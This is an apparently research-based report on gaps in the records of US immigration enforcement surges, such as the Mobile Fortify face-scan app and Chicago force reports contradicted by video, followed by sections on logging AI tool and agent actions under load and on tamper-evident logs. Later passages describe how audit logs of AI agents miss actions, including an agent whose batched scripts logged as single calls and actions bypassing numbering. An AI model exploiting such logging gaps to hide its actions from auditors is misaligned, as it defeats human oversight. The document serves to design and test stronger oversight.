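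Fuller figures for Minnesota's Operation Metro Surge come from a 278-page report by a state inquiry, the Minnesota Truth Council. Talking Points Memo's *Truth Council Attempts to Unravel Exactly What Happened in Operation Metro Surge* (2026) summarises the report. ICE normally has 80 deportation officers covering Minneapolis. DHS sent 100 more in early December 2025, another 2,000 by early January and 1,000 CBP officers by early February, bringing the total to roughly 40 times the usual number. At the peak they arrested about 100 people a day. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026), an advocacy article, cites a city estimate of 4,000 arrests in all and describes face recognition as integral to the operation. Officers also shot and killed two protesters.

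### How a Mobile Fortify scan works

The agents' face-recognition tool is a phone app called Mobile Fortify. ICE began using it on 20 May 2025, according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the list of AI uses that the department has to publish. A scan goes like this:

1. The agent photographs a person's face with the phone. ICE gives the person no chance to refuse.
2. The app sends the photograph to CBP, whose software compares it with faces in government databases.
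3. If no face matches, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints, and the software searches for those in another DHS database.
4. The app shows the agent any possible matches, with details such as name, date of birth, family relationships and possible citizenship status.

Cox reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026) that the app can also show the agent whether the person has an order of removal. The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

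CBP keeps every photograph and fingerprint for 15 years, even if nothing matched or the person is a US citizen. The app also attaches the location. These details come from a privacy threshold analysis, a short screening document that DHS completed in February 2025. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* describes the document.

If the system works as that document describes, nearly every scan leaves a record, however busy the agents are. But the record mostly describes the person scanned. Biometric Update's detailed account of the stored data mentions no field for why the agent chose that person or what the agent did next. Without such a field, an inspector with access to CBP's system might be able to count the scans in Minneapolis on a given day but could not tell which ones agents had good reason to make.

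The agent's decision matters because the app makes mistakes. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports testimony from a CBP official that the app returned two different names for one detained woman, both wrong. ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status. Stored photographs could help a reviewer reconstruct the misidentification later, if the system also kept both results and someone actually reviewed them.

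### In use before the assessments were finished

Mobile Fortify needed two separate assessments, one about privacy and one, under White House guidance, about the risks of the AI.

The privacy officers of ICE and CBP dealt with the first in the screening document, three months before ICE started using the app. They found the app "privacy sensitive" and wrote that it required a full privacy impact assessment and a public notice about the records it would create. ICE published no separate assessment for the app and pointed instead to a May 2019 assessment of its enforcement database. Biometric Update argues that the older assessment cannot cover the app, because it deals with the biometrics of people ICE already knows, and agents use the app on strangers. Advocacy groups complained about the missing assessment in EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025).

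DHS told The Washington Post that the app had "formal privacy oversight", with strict limits on who can see and use the data and how long the department keeps them, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*. But in October 2025 it refused to "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods" to 404 Media, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Limits on access and retention would protect the data, but they do not replace an assessment of whether agents should collect them this way.

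The evidence on the AI assessment is clearer because it comes from DHS. Its January 2026 inventory classes the app as "high-impact" and shows ICE's impact assessment as still in progress. The entry also lists pre-deployment testing, independent review, the fail-safe and the appeal process as unfinished, although agents had been using the app for eight months and the Chicago and Minnesota operations had both begun. The "operator training" field repeats the text about monitoring protocols from the line above it, so someone may have filled in the form in a hurry.

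Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Tech Used To Hunt Migrants* reports that White House budget office guidance, issued before the app went into use, told agencies to complete the assessment before deployment. In its inventory entry, CBP, which developed the app, reports that it has "sufficient monitoring protocols". ICE, which uses the app on the street, reports that it is still working out how to monitor it. ICE's entry also states that CBP owns and runs the matching software and that ICE did not test or evaluate it. CBP's monitoring of the software would not necessarily reveal how ICE agents choose whom to scan.

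Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI or stop using it, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that when DHS updated its inventory in July, it had filled in most of the risk sections for its high-impact tools. The article does not mention Mobile Fortify. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked what had happened between April and July with tools whose safeguards DHS had not previously described. DHS did not answer FedScoop's request for comment on either version of the inventory.

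Outside judgements of the inventory differ widely. The GAO found that it contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Tech Policy Press' commentary *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* says the risk fields appeared to be more than 80% empty. Both can be right, because most of the blanks may be legitimate. By FedScoop's count, DHS classed only 51 of its 205 active uses as high-impact, and the other 154 did not need the full set of safeguards. A field marked "in-progress" also isn't blank, though it contains very little information.

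### Chicago's force reports and the video

On paper, the agents in Chicago had plenty of rules about recording force. A CBP agent who used force had to tell a supervisor, file a report within 24 hours and complete it within 72. CBP's internal investigators and a review board were both supposed to examine every use of force. ICE officials testified that the agency's committees met monthly to conduct similar reviews.

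Body camera coverage was less consistent. One CBP official testified that every CBP agent in the operation had a body camera. Gregory Bovino, the Border Patrol chief who became the public face of the campaign, estimated that about 99% did. He did not have one himself until 30 October. ICE's tactical teams in Chicago had none, and an ICE official did not think the teams sent from elsewhere had any. On 17 October Ellis ordered agents who had cameras and training to switch the cameras on during enforcement, unless agency policy exempted them.

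Ellis then compared the video with the written reports, in an opinion dated 20 November 2025:

| Date | What agents reported | What Ellis saw on the video |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September | The crowd threw dangerous objects "without provocation" | Agents opened the gate on a quiet line of protesters and almost at once fired tear gas and pepper balls. Someone threw an object back afterwards |
| 26 September | Protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile" | Protesters were standing at least 30 feet away when agents first used force |
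| 12 October | A cyclist threw a bike at agents | Agents took a protester's bike and threw it aside, after using tear gas |

Most of the gaps in the records of the 2020 protests were missing or late reports. These three Chicago reports existed but were wrong. An auditor calculating a completeness rate would have counted all three as complete, and only a second, independent record could expose the errors.

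Wrong reports also spread. A CBP official gave the court a sworn declaration about the protests, then said under questioning that much of it came from force reports. The official had been out with agents only four or five times. DHS publicised the story about the bike and published a claim that a rock had hit Bovino before he threw tear gas in the Little Village neighbourhood. Bovino maintained for two days of sworn questioning that someone had at least thrown a rock at him first, then admitted on the third day that nobody had.

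The government answered that agents had behaved well and that video can mislead. Bovino called their conduct "more than exemplary". Ellis accepted a Border Patrol supervisor's testimony that cameras don't always capture everything agents face. But government lawyers had picked out many of the clips and directed the judge to them, so the sample is unlikely to have been biased against the agents. However, Ellis chose which contradictions to describe and did not say what share of the reports were accurate. An appeals court had temporarily blocked the resulting injunction by the time the opinion came out (Kawash and Nuñez, 2025, *Federal judge's report shares details on use of force*), though a temporary block does not settle whether the judge's findings were right.

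### A report drafted by ChatGPT

In a footnote, Ellis described body-camera video from 3 October in which an agent gave ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, and asked it to write the narrative for a report. Ellis wrote that using ChatGPT this way "further undermines their credibility" and might explain why the reports were inaccurate. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) adds that the practice could further erode public confidence in how police have handled the crackdown.

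Ellis identified only one instance, and the footnote uses the qualifier "to the extent that" when discussing agents' use of ChatGPT for reports. The footnote does not show that the practice was common, or that ChatGPT wrote any of the false statements in the table above.

Still, the episode shows how AI can weaken a record while making it look better. A force report is useful because the person who used force has to say what they saw and why they acted. If an agent supplies one sentence and the software writes a page, the rest has to come from the images or from the software's predictions of what usually happens. The report may be longer and more fluent than the agent's own account, so a reviewer may be less likely to question it. The reviewer could separate the agent's memory from the software's additions only if the agency kept the agent's original sentence, the images and the first draft.

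The agent may have been overworked and wanted a tool that could turn a sentence into a report. But an agent might also use such a tool to make a weak justification sound confident. Ellis learned that the agent had used it because a camera was running, and an agent determined to hide the practice would probably have avoided being recorded.

### The text messages after 9 April

Text messages between senior officials could show who pressed for Mobile Fortify and what those officials knew about the unfinished assessments, though the messages are not themselves records of AI use. In July 2025 American Oversight, a left-leaning watchdog group, asked DHS for senior officials' messages about deploying the National Guard to protests in Los Angeles. DHS replied on 23 July that text-message data generated after 9 April "is no longer maintained". The group tried again on 21 August, and within two and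 a half hours DHS said it had no records and could no longer search text messages, according to American Oversight's *Lawsuit Spurs DHS Notice to Noem, Other Top Officials*.

American Oversight sued on 20 October. DHS then called the matter a "misunderstanding", Law&Crime reported. According to the group's *DHS Admits It Provided Erroneous Information on Texts of Noem*, the department conceded that its earlier statement was wrong but did not confirm that it had followed the law on keeping records. DHS later sent Secretary Kristi Noem and other officials a notice to preserve their records.

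That notice can't recover anything already lost. American Oversight and DHS were still in court in March 2026, when they filed a *Joint Status Report* (2026) on seven requests for messages from the previous spring and summer. Two weeks later, after Noem had left office, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked DHS to confirm that it had kept everything Noem and the adviser Corey Lewandowski had written. They noted that DHS had also lost an acting secretary's messages at the end of the first Trump administration. Poor retention at the department therefore predates this surge, though that doesn't show whether anybody wanted these particular messages to disappear.

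### Fewer people to check

DHS has relied on its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties to check that its AI tools comply with civil-rights rules. Tech Policy Press describes that office as severely diminished under the Trump administration, and Biometric Update says much the same about the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body Congress created after the attacks of 2001. Both descriptions come from critics and neither includes staffing figures, so it is hard to tell how much checking the two bodies could still do.

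The department's inspector general kept working. DHS OIG's *Oversight Reviews of DHS Immigration Enforcement Programs* (2026) lists several open reviews, which the office promises to finish as quickly as its standards allow. In February 2026 Senator Tammy Duckworth accused Noem of intimidating the inspector general over investigations into Border Patrol agents' use of force, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Inspector General launches investigations into ICE, CBP*. Duckworth is a political opponent of Noem, and her accusation is not a finding.

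Reviewers would also struggle to judge licence-plate searches if agents gave vague reasons, since a word like "immigration" would fit almost any search an ICE agent makes. ICE put its own AI tool for capturing and analysing plates into operation in September 2025. FedScoop reports that in the July 2026 inventory, ICE moved the tool back to "pilot" status without explanation and removed every entry about its safeguards. Those entries had all read "in-progress", so the public lost little information. But pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are small and short, and the inventory no longer shows whether ICE is working on any safeguards for the tool. Even a full entry would not have included agents' reasons for individual searches.

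The number of users may grow. Cox reports that ICE plans to offer a similar face-recognition app to local police agencies, potentially more than a thousand of them. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project says it is unclear whether anyone could audit the data from those scans.

### Minnesota's truth council

Minnesota's Democratic governor, Tim Walz, created the truth council by executive order in March 2026 to document the operation from outside the federal government. According to The Advocates for Human Rights' *Governor's Council on Recording the Truth of Operation Metro Surge* (2026), the council published its final report and a separate record of state data on 1 December and is accepting written stories until the end of the month. The Advocates for Human Rights, an advocacy organisation, carries out the council's work, although the council describes itself as independent and non-partisan.

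The Minnesota Truth Council's report is the best public account of the operation's scale, but it is less helpful on the agents' records. It relies mostly on hundreds of witnesses who came forward, according to Talking Points Memo. A witness can describe an agent pointing a phone at someone's face, but usually can't know which names came up on the screen or whether the agent believed them. Witnesses who volunteer are also likely to have had worse experiences than most. The council does not investigate the operation's three shootings, according to JURIST's *Minnesota Truth Council to document impact of ICE surge*, so its findings can't be compared with the agents' own reports of the most serious uses of force.

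Human Rights Watch's *US Federal Government Terrorized Minnesota Communities* (2026), a 180-page investigation by an advocacy group, concludes that the deployment led to widespread human rights violations. Both inquiries provide evidence about what agents did, but neither can replace the log of a scan or show why an assessment was late.

### Which explanation fits which failure

| Failure | Explanation that fits best | Why doubt remains |
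|---|---|---|
| ICE used Mobile Fortify before finishing its AI assessment | Speed came first | An agency avoiding scrutiny would also delay |
| ICE relied on a 2019 privacy assessment | Speed came first, or ICE avoided scrutiny | ICE may sincerely think the old assessment covers the app |
| ICE's tactical teams had no body cameras | Nobody built the record | ICE had not yet issued cameras everywhere, and the reason is unclear |
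| Video contradicted force reports | Agents avoided blame | Ellis gives no overall error rate |
| An agent had ChatGPT write a narrative | The agent lacked time | The agent may have wanted a stronger justification |
| DHS said it no longer kept text messages | Nobody built a reliable archive, or officials avoided scrutiny | DHS withdrew the statement, and the fate of the messages is unclear |
| DHS's civil-rights office shrank | Speed came first, or leaders avoided scrutiny | Critics' accounts give no reason for the cuts |
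| ICE removed safeguard entries for its licence-plate tool | None clearly | ICE gave no reason |

Of the four explanations, the desire to avoid blame has the most direct support, which comes from the Chicago video. Tired people would sometimes make mistakes that made the agents look worse than they were, but in the contradictions Judge Ellis describes, the written account made the agents' force look more justified. Her selection of examples may exaggerate the pattern, but Bovino's changing story about the rock is hard to explain by a shortage of time.

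The lack-of-time explanation has surprisingly little support, given the size of the surge, because DHS multiplied the number of agents along with the work. Minneapolis had about 100 arrests a day and 2,000 to 3,000 extra officers, or one daily arrest for every 20 to 30 of those officers, so arrest paperwork alone should not have overwhelmed anybody. But arrests are a poor measure of total workload, since agents also faced protests and may have scanned many people for each one they arrested. Workload might explain more about the reviewers if the boards that read force reports stayed the same size while the number of reports rose.

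Poor design explains some gaps. CBP stores the photograph from every Mobile Fortify scan, but the system seems to record much more about the public than about the agent. The military's AI records had a different fault, because Central Command could not say whether AI had helped choose a target. DHS's public lists of its AI tools were also incomplete long before the surge. According to Lawfare, records that advocacy groups obtained through litigation show that ICE ran roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, while DHS's public inventory listed only 23.

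This case does not show whether officials were putting speed first or avoiding scrutiny. An official who means to finish an assessment later and one who hopes never to finish it would both leave the same "in-progress" entry in the inventory, but they should act differently afterwards. DHS filled in most of its risk sections by July 2026, about five months after the Minnesota operation wound down, which is roughly what one would expect if officials had put speed first and left oversight for later. ICE's removal of the licence-plate entries fits that explanation poorly, because deleting an answer saves no time. Messages between senior officials in the spring of 2025 might show why ICE launched Mobile Fortify without the assessment its privacy officers had asked for, but those are among the messages that DHS at first said it had not kept.

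No one can yet say how much the surge itself damaged the records. That would require comparing force reports with video from the same agencies in an ordinary month, and Ellis examined only the months of the operation.

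## Can automatic logs keep up when use surges?

Automatic logs should supply the records that people have no time to write, as long as computers can keep up. Computers can fall behind too, because a surge multiplies the entries they have to store.

### How software stores an entry

When a detective runs a face search, the software creates a log entry and puts it in a buffer, an area of memory where entries are held until they can be saved. A separate process writes entries from the buffer to disk, and the disk returns an acknowledgement once it has stored the entry. Memory loses its contents when the power fails, so an entry is safe only after the acknowledgement.

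The tool can show the detective the results at once or wait for the acknowledgement. Showing them at once is faster, but a crash before the acknowledgement leaves a search with no record. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the example of an AI agent that asks permission to refund a customer $450. The control software approves, the agent pays, and a moment later the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries. The log still passes its integrity check because the surviving entries are intact, even if each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before it (a hash chain). An auditor would find a refund that nobody seems to have authorised and no sign that an entry is missing.

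Waiting for the acknowledgement can cause the opposite error. If the computer crashes after storing the entry but before showing the results, the log contains a use that never took place. That is usually better than a missing entry, because it gives an inspector something to ask about.

### When entries arrive too fast

Suppose a logger can write 1,000 entries a second and a surge brings 3,000. The buffer gains 2,000 entries a second, so if it has room for 60,000, it fills in 30 seconds. After that, the logger loses two thirds of new entries unless the tool slows down or stops. In general, a buffer with room for *B* entries lasts *B* / (*a* − *s*) seconds, where *a* is the number of entries arriving each second and *s* is the number the logger can write in that time.

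| Set-up | Buffer full after | Lost in a 10-minute surge | Lost in a 1-hour surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 seconds | 63% | 66% |
| Buffer ten times as large | 5 minutes | 33% | 61% |
| Logger twice as fast | 1 minute | 30% | 33% |
| Logger three times as fast | Never | 0% | 0% |

A bigger buffer helps with a short burst but makes little difference in a long surge, which requires a faster logger. It also puts more entries at risk, because a crash destroys any still waiting in it. Different software discards different entries when the buffer overflows. OPA, a widely used program for checking actions against rules, discards the oldest ones, so a surge could erase the record of how it began.

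### The price of waiting for the disk

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, tested a prototype that checks each AI request against a policy, then returns a signed receipt showing whether the record has reached the disk. On an Apple M4 Pro computer with four workers running in parallel, the prototype handled 27,193 requests a second without waiting for records to reach the disk, and about 242 when it waited. The median wait rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. With eight workers, it still handled only about 243 requests a second when waiting for the disk, and each request waited twice as long as with four, because the prototype stores entries one at a time to keep them in order.

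Shaw tested a fuller system, which approves or refuses each action an AI agent wants to take and stores the decision before answering. On one laptop, it sustained a median of 58.5 decisions a second for a single customer while answering 99% of requests within half a second. Results ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 decisions a second over five runs. The system spent only about a fifth of the time it took to store each entry waiting for the disk, and much of the rest on messages to and from the database. Four customers with separate logs together got about three times as many decisions as one, so an organisation can also raise the limit by splitting its log.

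Even at 58.5 decisions a second, a log can record about five million a day. US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, and such a log could have stored 5,000 entries for each. A police unit that runs 200 face searches a day would never come close to the limit. So when people start each use themselves, the speed of safe logging is a poor excuse for missing entries. AI agents can easily exceed the limit. If 1,000 agents each act once every ten seconds, they produce 100 decisions a second, and Shaw's system began turning some requests away at about 80 a second.

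### Losses under load

Some logs contain many entries for each use. Security teams often log system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) compared their own system, Nitro, with an earlier one, QuickLog2. Both let auditors detect altered entries. They ran seven stress tests, such as a simulated mail server, 30 times each on virtual machines with 36 processor cores. QuickLog2 lost 31% to 98% of log data, depending on the test, while Nitro lost 0% to 2.2%. Logging with Nitro also added 10 to 25 times less processor time.

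QuickLog2 is built on Linux's standard audit software, which discards entries under load. Zhao and colleagues also added tamper protection to a fast logger called eAudit, and its losses rose from at most 5% to between 10% and 52%. A buyer who adds protection to an existing log may therefore make it less complete under load. Nitro avoids this partly by letting each processor core sign its own entries. Its designers also calculated that the cores could send at most about 6 megabytes between transfers, and made the main buffer 64 megabytes. An agency could likewise prepare for a surge by planning for the most its tools could produce rather than for an average day. But Nitro holds entries in memory for about a second, so a power cut would still destroy the latest ones.

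A much lighter load can also cause lost records if several programs write to the same file. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found that an AI agent's ledger lost 9.66% of its records with two programs writing at once, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. The ledger was complete when actions came one at a time, so a test on a quiet day would have missed the fault. The software that read the ledger also skipped damaged lines without warning. The losses stopped when Jing made the programs take turns and wait for the disk, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long.

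Outages also cause logs to lose entries. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded sessions of AI agents on a test system with two logs, one kept by the agents' software and one by the servers that received their requests. Each log reached storage through its own relay program. In runs of about two minutes, Theodoro shut down both relays for 15 to 45 seconds. Theodoro did not deliberately delete any entries and kept the logging software's default settings. On average, one log missed 19% of actions and the other missed 30%.

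If those losses had been independent, about 6% of actions would have been missing from both logs. The actual figure was about 17%, because the same outage hit both. Such shared losses are the problem with estimating a total from two partial lists in a crisis. An estimate from the two logs alone gave a range that included the true total in only 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro added evidence of what the agents had changed or sent, the range included it in 269 of the 277. Another 23 runs had technical faults, and counting those as failures gives 269 of 300. After a network failure, an agency should therefore check its search log against something that doesn't depend on the network, such as the supplier's bill.

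### Stop the tool, or let it run unrecorded?

If logging fails, a fail-closed tool stops, while a fail-open tool keeps working without a record. Shaw tested the fail-closed approach by crashing, freezing or slowing parts of the system, usually for 20 seconds. Across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, every decision that reached an agent was in the log. When Shaw let the database acknowledge entries before writing them to disk, crashes lost seven decisions across five runs, with at least one lost in each run. Shaw ran the tests on one laptop, with one fault at a time, and built both the system and the program that checked it.

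The drawback was that the tool refused about 19% of all requests. A slow network alone could cause refusals. When Shaw delayed messages to and from the database by a twentieth of a second each way, only about 12% of requests sent during the delay received a decision. A congested network, which is likely in a crisis, could therefore nearly stop a fail-closed tool even if nothing broke.

A hospital should usually choose fail-open. Software that warns doctors about dangerous drug doses should keep working even when the log server is full, because a patient could die without the warning, and the log would only help someone later.

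A police face search tool can usually block searches when it can't log them, because identifying a shop robber an hour later does little harm, while an unrecorded search is very hard to discover. But a delay could be dangerous in a kidnapping, so a supervisor might need the power to unlock the tool. That would also make officers less likely to use their own phones instead.

For weapons, the choice depends on the target. A planned strike on a building can wait for the log to recover, but a system that shoots down incoming missiles can't. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reports that US commanders in the 1991 Gulf War had portable data recorders for the Patriot, a missile defence system, but chose not to use them because they believed a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February their data revealed a timing error that grew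 the longer a Patriot ran, so that its radar increasingly looked in the wrong place.

On 25 February a Patriot battery that had been running for more than 100 hours failed to track an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Corrected software arrived the next day. American recordings might have shown sooner how bad the error became, but the Army didn't fully use even the Israeli recordings it had. It never calculated from them that a battery could run safely for only about 20 hours. A restart of 60 to 90 seconds would have cleared the error, but the Army warned users only about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant.

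The missing recordings also mean that nobody can say precisely how often the Patriot hit its targets in the Gulf War, according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992). Only about 9% of launches produced strong evidence of a destroyed missile.

### A minimum record on the device

When the main log is down, a tool can also keep running, save a minimum record on the user's device, and forward it when power or the network returns. The Israeli army's casualty tags did something similar for patients. For an AI tool, the minimum record might be the user's account, the time, an ID number for that use, and a note that the main log was down.

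Shaw's system has a version of this for roles set to fail open. If no decision arrives within about two seconds, the agent's software writes a marker to a local file, waits until it is safely on disk, and lets the action go ahead. Writing a similar line to a local file took 0.09 milliseconds, compared with about 13 for a full database entry, so a local file can keep up with a far larger surge.

When Shaw crashed the database for 20 seconds, agents set to fail closed had 199 of 2,183 actions refused. Agents set to fail open carried out all 1,888 of theirs, but 62 of those left only a marker. Every action that ran left a record of some kind. Shaw did not test crashes of the agent's own device, and a marker on a phone or drone is lost if someone destroys the device before it reconnects.

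Adding the two kinds of record together can count some actions twice, which overstates the completeness rate. In another test, 65 actions appeared both as a marker and as a full entry because the decision came through after the agent's software had stopped waiting. If each use has an identifying number, an auditor can match the duplicates and count each action once.

Buyers should also check the default setting. Shaw's system fails open by default, even for agents whose actions it is supposed to block, so an organisation that wants it to fail closed has to change the setting.

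### Police cameras that switch on automatically

Body cameras usually depend on an officer pressing a button. Peterson and Lawrence (2024) examined more than a million cases in which a Milwaukee officer attended an event. Officers switched on their cameras in 41.5% of calls from the public and 44.1% of activities they started themselves. The rules may not have required video every time, so these figures don't measure how much of the required video was recorded. *Activate Compliance* covers only situations in which a department's policy required video. Over a ten-month pilot, whether officers switched on their cameras depended on the type of encounter and on their experience and gender.

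A sensor would start recording by the same rule for every officer. The Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, describes cameras that start when an officer leaves the patrol car or draws a gun. *The Need for Policy-Based Automatic Recording in Today’s Body-Worn Camera Programs*, in Police Chief Magazine, lists other triggers, including emergency lights, vehicle speed and running. Some cameras also save the two minutes before an officer falls. The Milwaukee and pilot figures come from cameras that officers switched on by hand, so they give a reason to automate but don't measure how much automation would help.

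These triggers suit ordinary patrols better than protests. An officer in a riot line may stand for hours without driving, running or drawing a gun, and hitting someone with a baton or using pepper spray wouldn't set off any of them. The triggers also wouldn't have helped the New York officers whose batteries ran out in 2020, or the Cleveland squad that left its cameras at the station. A department could record continuously at protests, but it would need more batteries and far more reviewing time.

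False alarms add to that reviewing time. Versaterm admits in *Navigating Manual vs. Automatic Activation in Police Camera Use* that a sensor that detects running can start the camera when an officer goes jogging. This is fairly convincing because Versaterm sells automatic triggers.

Rules may help even without new equipment. *Departmental policies key to police officers' decisions to activate body-worn cameras* (2022) reports that in Phoenix, Arizona, departmental policy may have been the biggest influence on whether officers switched on their cameras. Similarly, leaders in the US Rangers got medics to fill in casualty cards that other units left blank.

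### What no machine can fill in

A securely stored record can still contain a false reason or come from a shared login. Beshane's prototype signs and protects each record, but another program supplies the user's identity, the AI model's name and the time, and the prototype does not check them.

If software suggested a reason for the detective to accept, the record would contain the program's guess, which is the same problem as with the force report drafted by ChatGPT. AI agents can also generate a reason for every action they take, but that reason is another output from the model and may not describe what caused the action.

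A log can also miss most of what an agent does with an approved tool. In one of Theodoro's experiments, an agent could put many operations into a script and run them together. It carried out 86% of its 1,283 actions this way. The logs included every call but recorded each script as a single one, so an auditor who counted calls would have missed most of the agent's work.

Use of unapproved tools is even harder to track. Numbering each use, like cheques in a chequebook, helps an auditor spot lost entries, but not uses that never received a number. In Theodoro's simulations, a range estimated from gaps in the numbers included the true total about 94% of the time when the log lost entries at random. When 5% of actions bypassed the system that issued the numbers, the range included the true total only 0.2% of the time. A range estimated from three overlapping logs still included it 93% of the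 time, since actions that bypassed one log could appear in another. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) similarly notes that signing a log cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded.

Comparing the agency's own logs may not reveal a face search run on a detective's phone. An auditor could instead pick arrests whose files mention a face match and look for the search that produced it. This would still miss every unofficial search that didn't lead to an arrest.

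## Can a log be protected from the people it describes?

Even if a log survives a surge intact, someone can change it afterwards. Most officers can't get into the server, but its administrator can, and the administrator works for the organisation that the log might embarrass. If people avoid records because they fear blame, as the second view holds, the log needs protection from the organisation that owns it.

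No software can stop an owner from wiping a disk. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that preventing deletion takes hardware, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Cryptography can only let someone else detect the deletion later.

### Fingerprints and chains

A cryptographic hash is a function that turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common hash, produces 32 bytes whether the text is a name or a library. The methods below all assume that nobody can find two texts with the same fingerprint.

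In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), *e*(*i*))

Here *e*(*i*) is entry number *i*, *h*(*i*) is its fingerprint and *H* is the hash. A toy hash can show the effect of a change. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the entry and keeps the last two digits. A detective runs four face searches, and each entry holds only a case number. The chain starts from 0 and the first case number is 12, so the first fingerprint is 12. The second case number is 45, and 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, so the second fingerprint is 29. Later, someone changes the case number in entry 2 from 45 to 46.

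| Entry | Case number | Original fingerprint | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45, changed to 46 | 29 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | 40 |
| 4 | 8 | 39 | 88 |

If the forger changes only the case number, an auditor who recalculates the chain gets a fingerprint of 30 where the log has 29. If the forger corrects that fingerprint too, the third one no longer matches. The forger therefore has to replace every fingerprint from entry 2 to the end.

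The toy hash would be useless in practice, because a forger could also change case 30 to case 23. That brings the third fingerprint back to 33 and leaves the rest of the chain unchanged. With a real hash, nobody should be able to find such a substitute.

### Why a chain needs an anchor

An owner can replace all the fingerprints. The rebuilt chain of 12, 30, 40 and 88 is valid, and an auditor who has only the log can't tell that it once ended in 39. A recent prototype, described below, records an entry in about 48 millionths of a second. At that speed, an owner could rebuild a chain of a million entries in about a minute.

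An external anchor solves this problem. It is a fingerprint of the log, which the owner periodically sends to someone the owner does not control. Suppose the police force sent the number 39 to a court clerk on the evening of the fourth search. If the force later produces a log that ends in 88, the clerk's note shows the change. The clerk doesn't need to see any of the cases.

The anchor can also be published. Crosby and Wallach mention a newspaper in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, and some newer systems use a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party runs. A blockchain is useful when two sides never agreed on whom to trust, as when two countries disagree about a strike. A police force and its inspectorate can agree in advance on a court or a commercial timestamping service, which may be cheaper and simpler.

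An anchor protects only the entries that came before it. If a force lodges one every midnight and something goes wrong in the afternoon, it has until midnight to rewrite the entries about it.

### Forward-secure keys

Schneier and Kelsey's design protects earlier entries even when no anchor has left the machine. It uses an authentication code, a short tag that only someone with a secret key can calculate for a given entry. The logging machine and a trusted outside party start with the same key. After each entry, the machine hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one:

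*A*(*j* + 1) = *H*(*A*(*j*))

Because nobody can run a hash backwards, someone who seizes the machine after entry 500 will find key 501 but can't calculate keys 1 to 500, and so can't forge the tags on the earlier entries. The trusted party still has the first key and can recalculate the others from it to check the log. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2003) later formally defined the idea, presented designs with security proofs, and applied it to access logs.

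The intruder can still delete old entries but cannot replace them with convincing fakes. The intruder can also write anything from then on, and Schneier and Kelsey say no security measure can protect those later entries.

Forward-secure keys suit a drone or a soldier's phone that an enemy might capture. The device also encrypts each entry with a key derived from that entry's authentication key, so the captor can't read the old entries either.

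This approach is less useful against a dishonest agency. Crosby and Wallach note that it assumes the logging machine is honest until someone takes it over, whereas they assume that the log's owner may cheat from the start. An agency that set up its own machine could have kept a copy of the first key. To prevent this, an outside body would have to supply a sealed device and keep the first key to itself.

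### Checking one entry among a million

To check one old entry in a hash chain against today's anchor, an auditor needs every entry in between. This is slow, and the auditor sees many cases unrelated to the complaint.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For the four face searches, the software hashes each entry to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then hashes *a* with *b* to get *g*, and *c* with *d* to get *h*. It hashes *g* with *h* to get the root, *k*, which the owner lodges as the anchor.

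To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the owner hands over the entry along with *a* and *h*. The auditor hashes the entry to get *b*, hashes *a* with *b* to get *g*, and hashes *g* with *h*. If the result is *k*, the entry was in the log when the owner lodged the anchor. This is called an inclusion proof. It needs two hashes for a log of four entries and one more each time the log doubles, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a proof of about 3 kilobytes, whereas a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

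A consistency proof shows that a new version of a log still contains the old one unchanged. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives an example in which a log grows from four entries to seven. The owner supplies one hash, *l*, that covers the three new entries. The auditor, who has kept the old root, *k*, hashes *k* with *l* and should get the new root. If the owner had altered entry 2, the new root would not match. Other sizes can need more hashes, but a log of 1,048,576 entries never needs more than 21.

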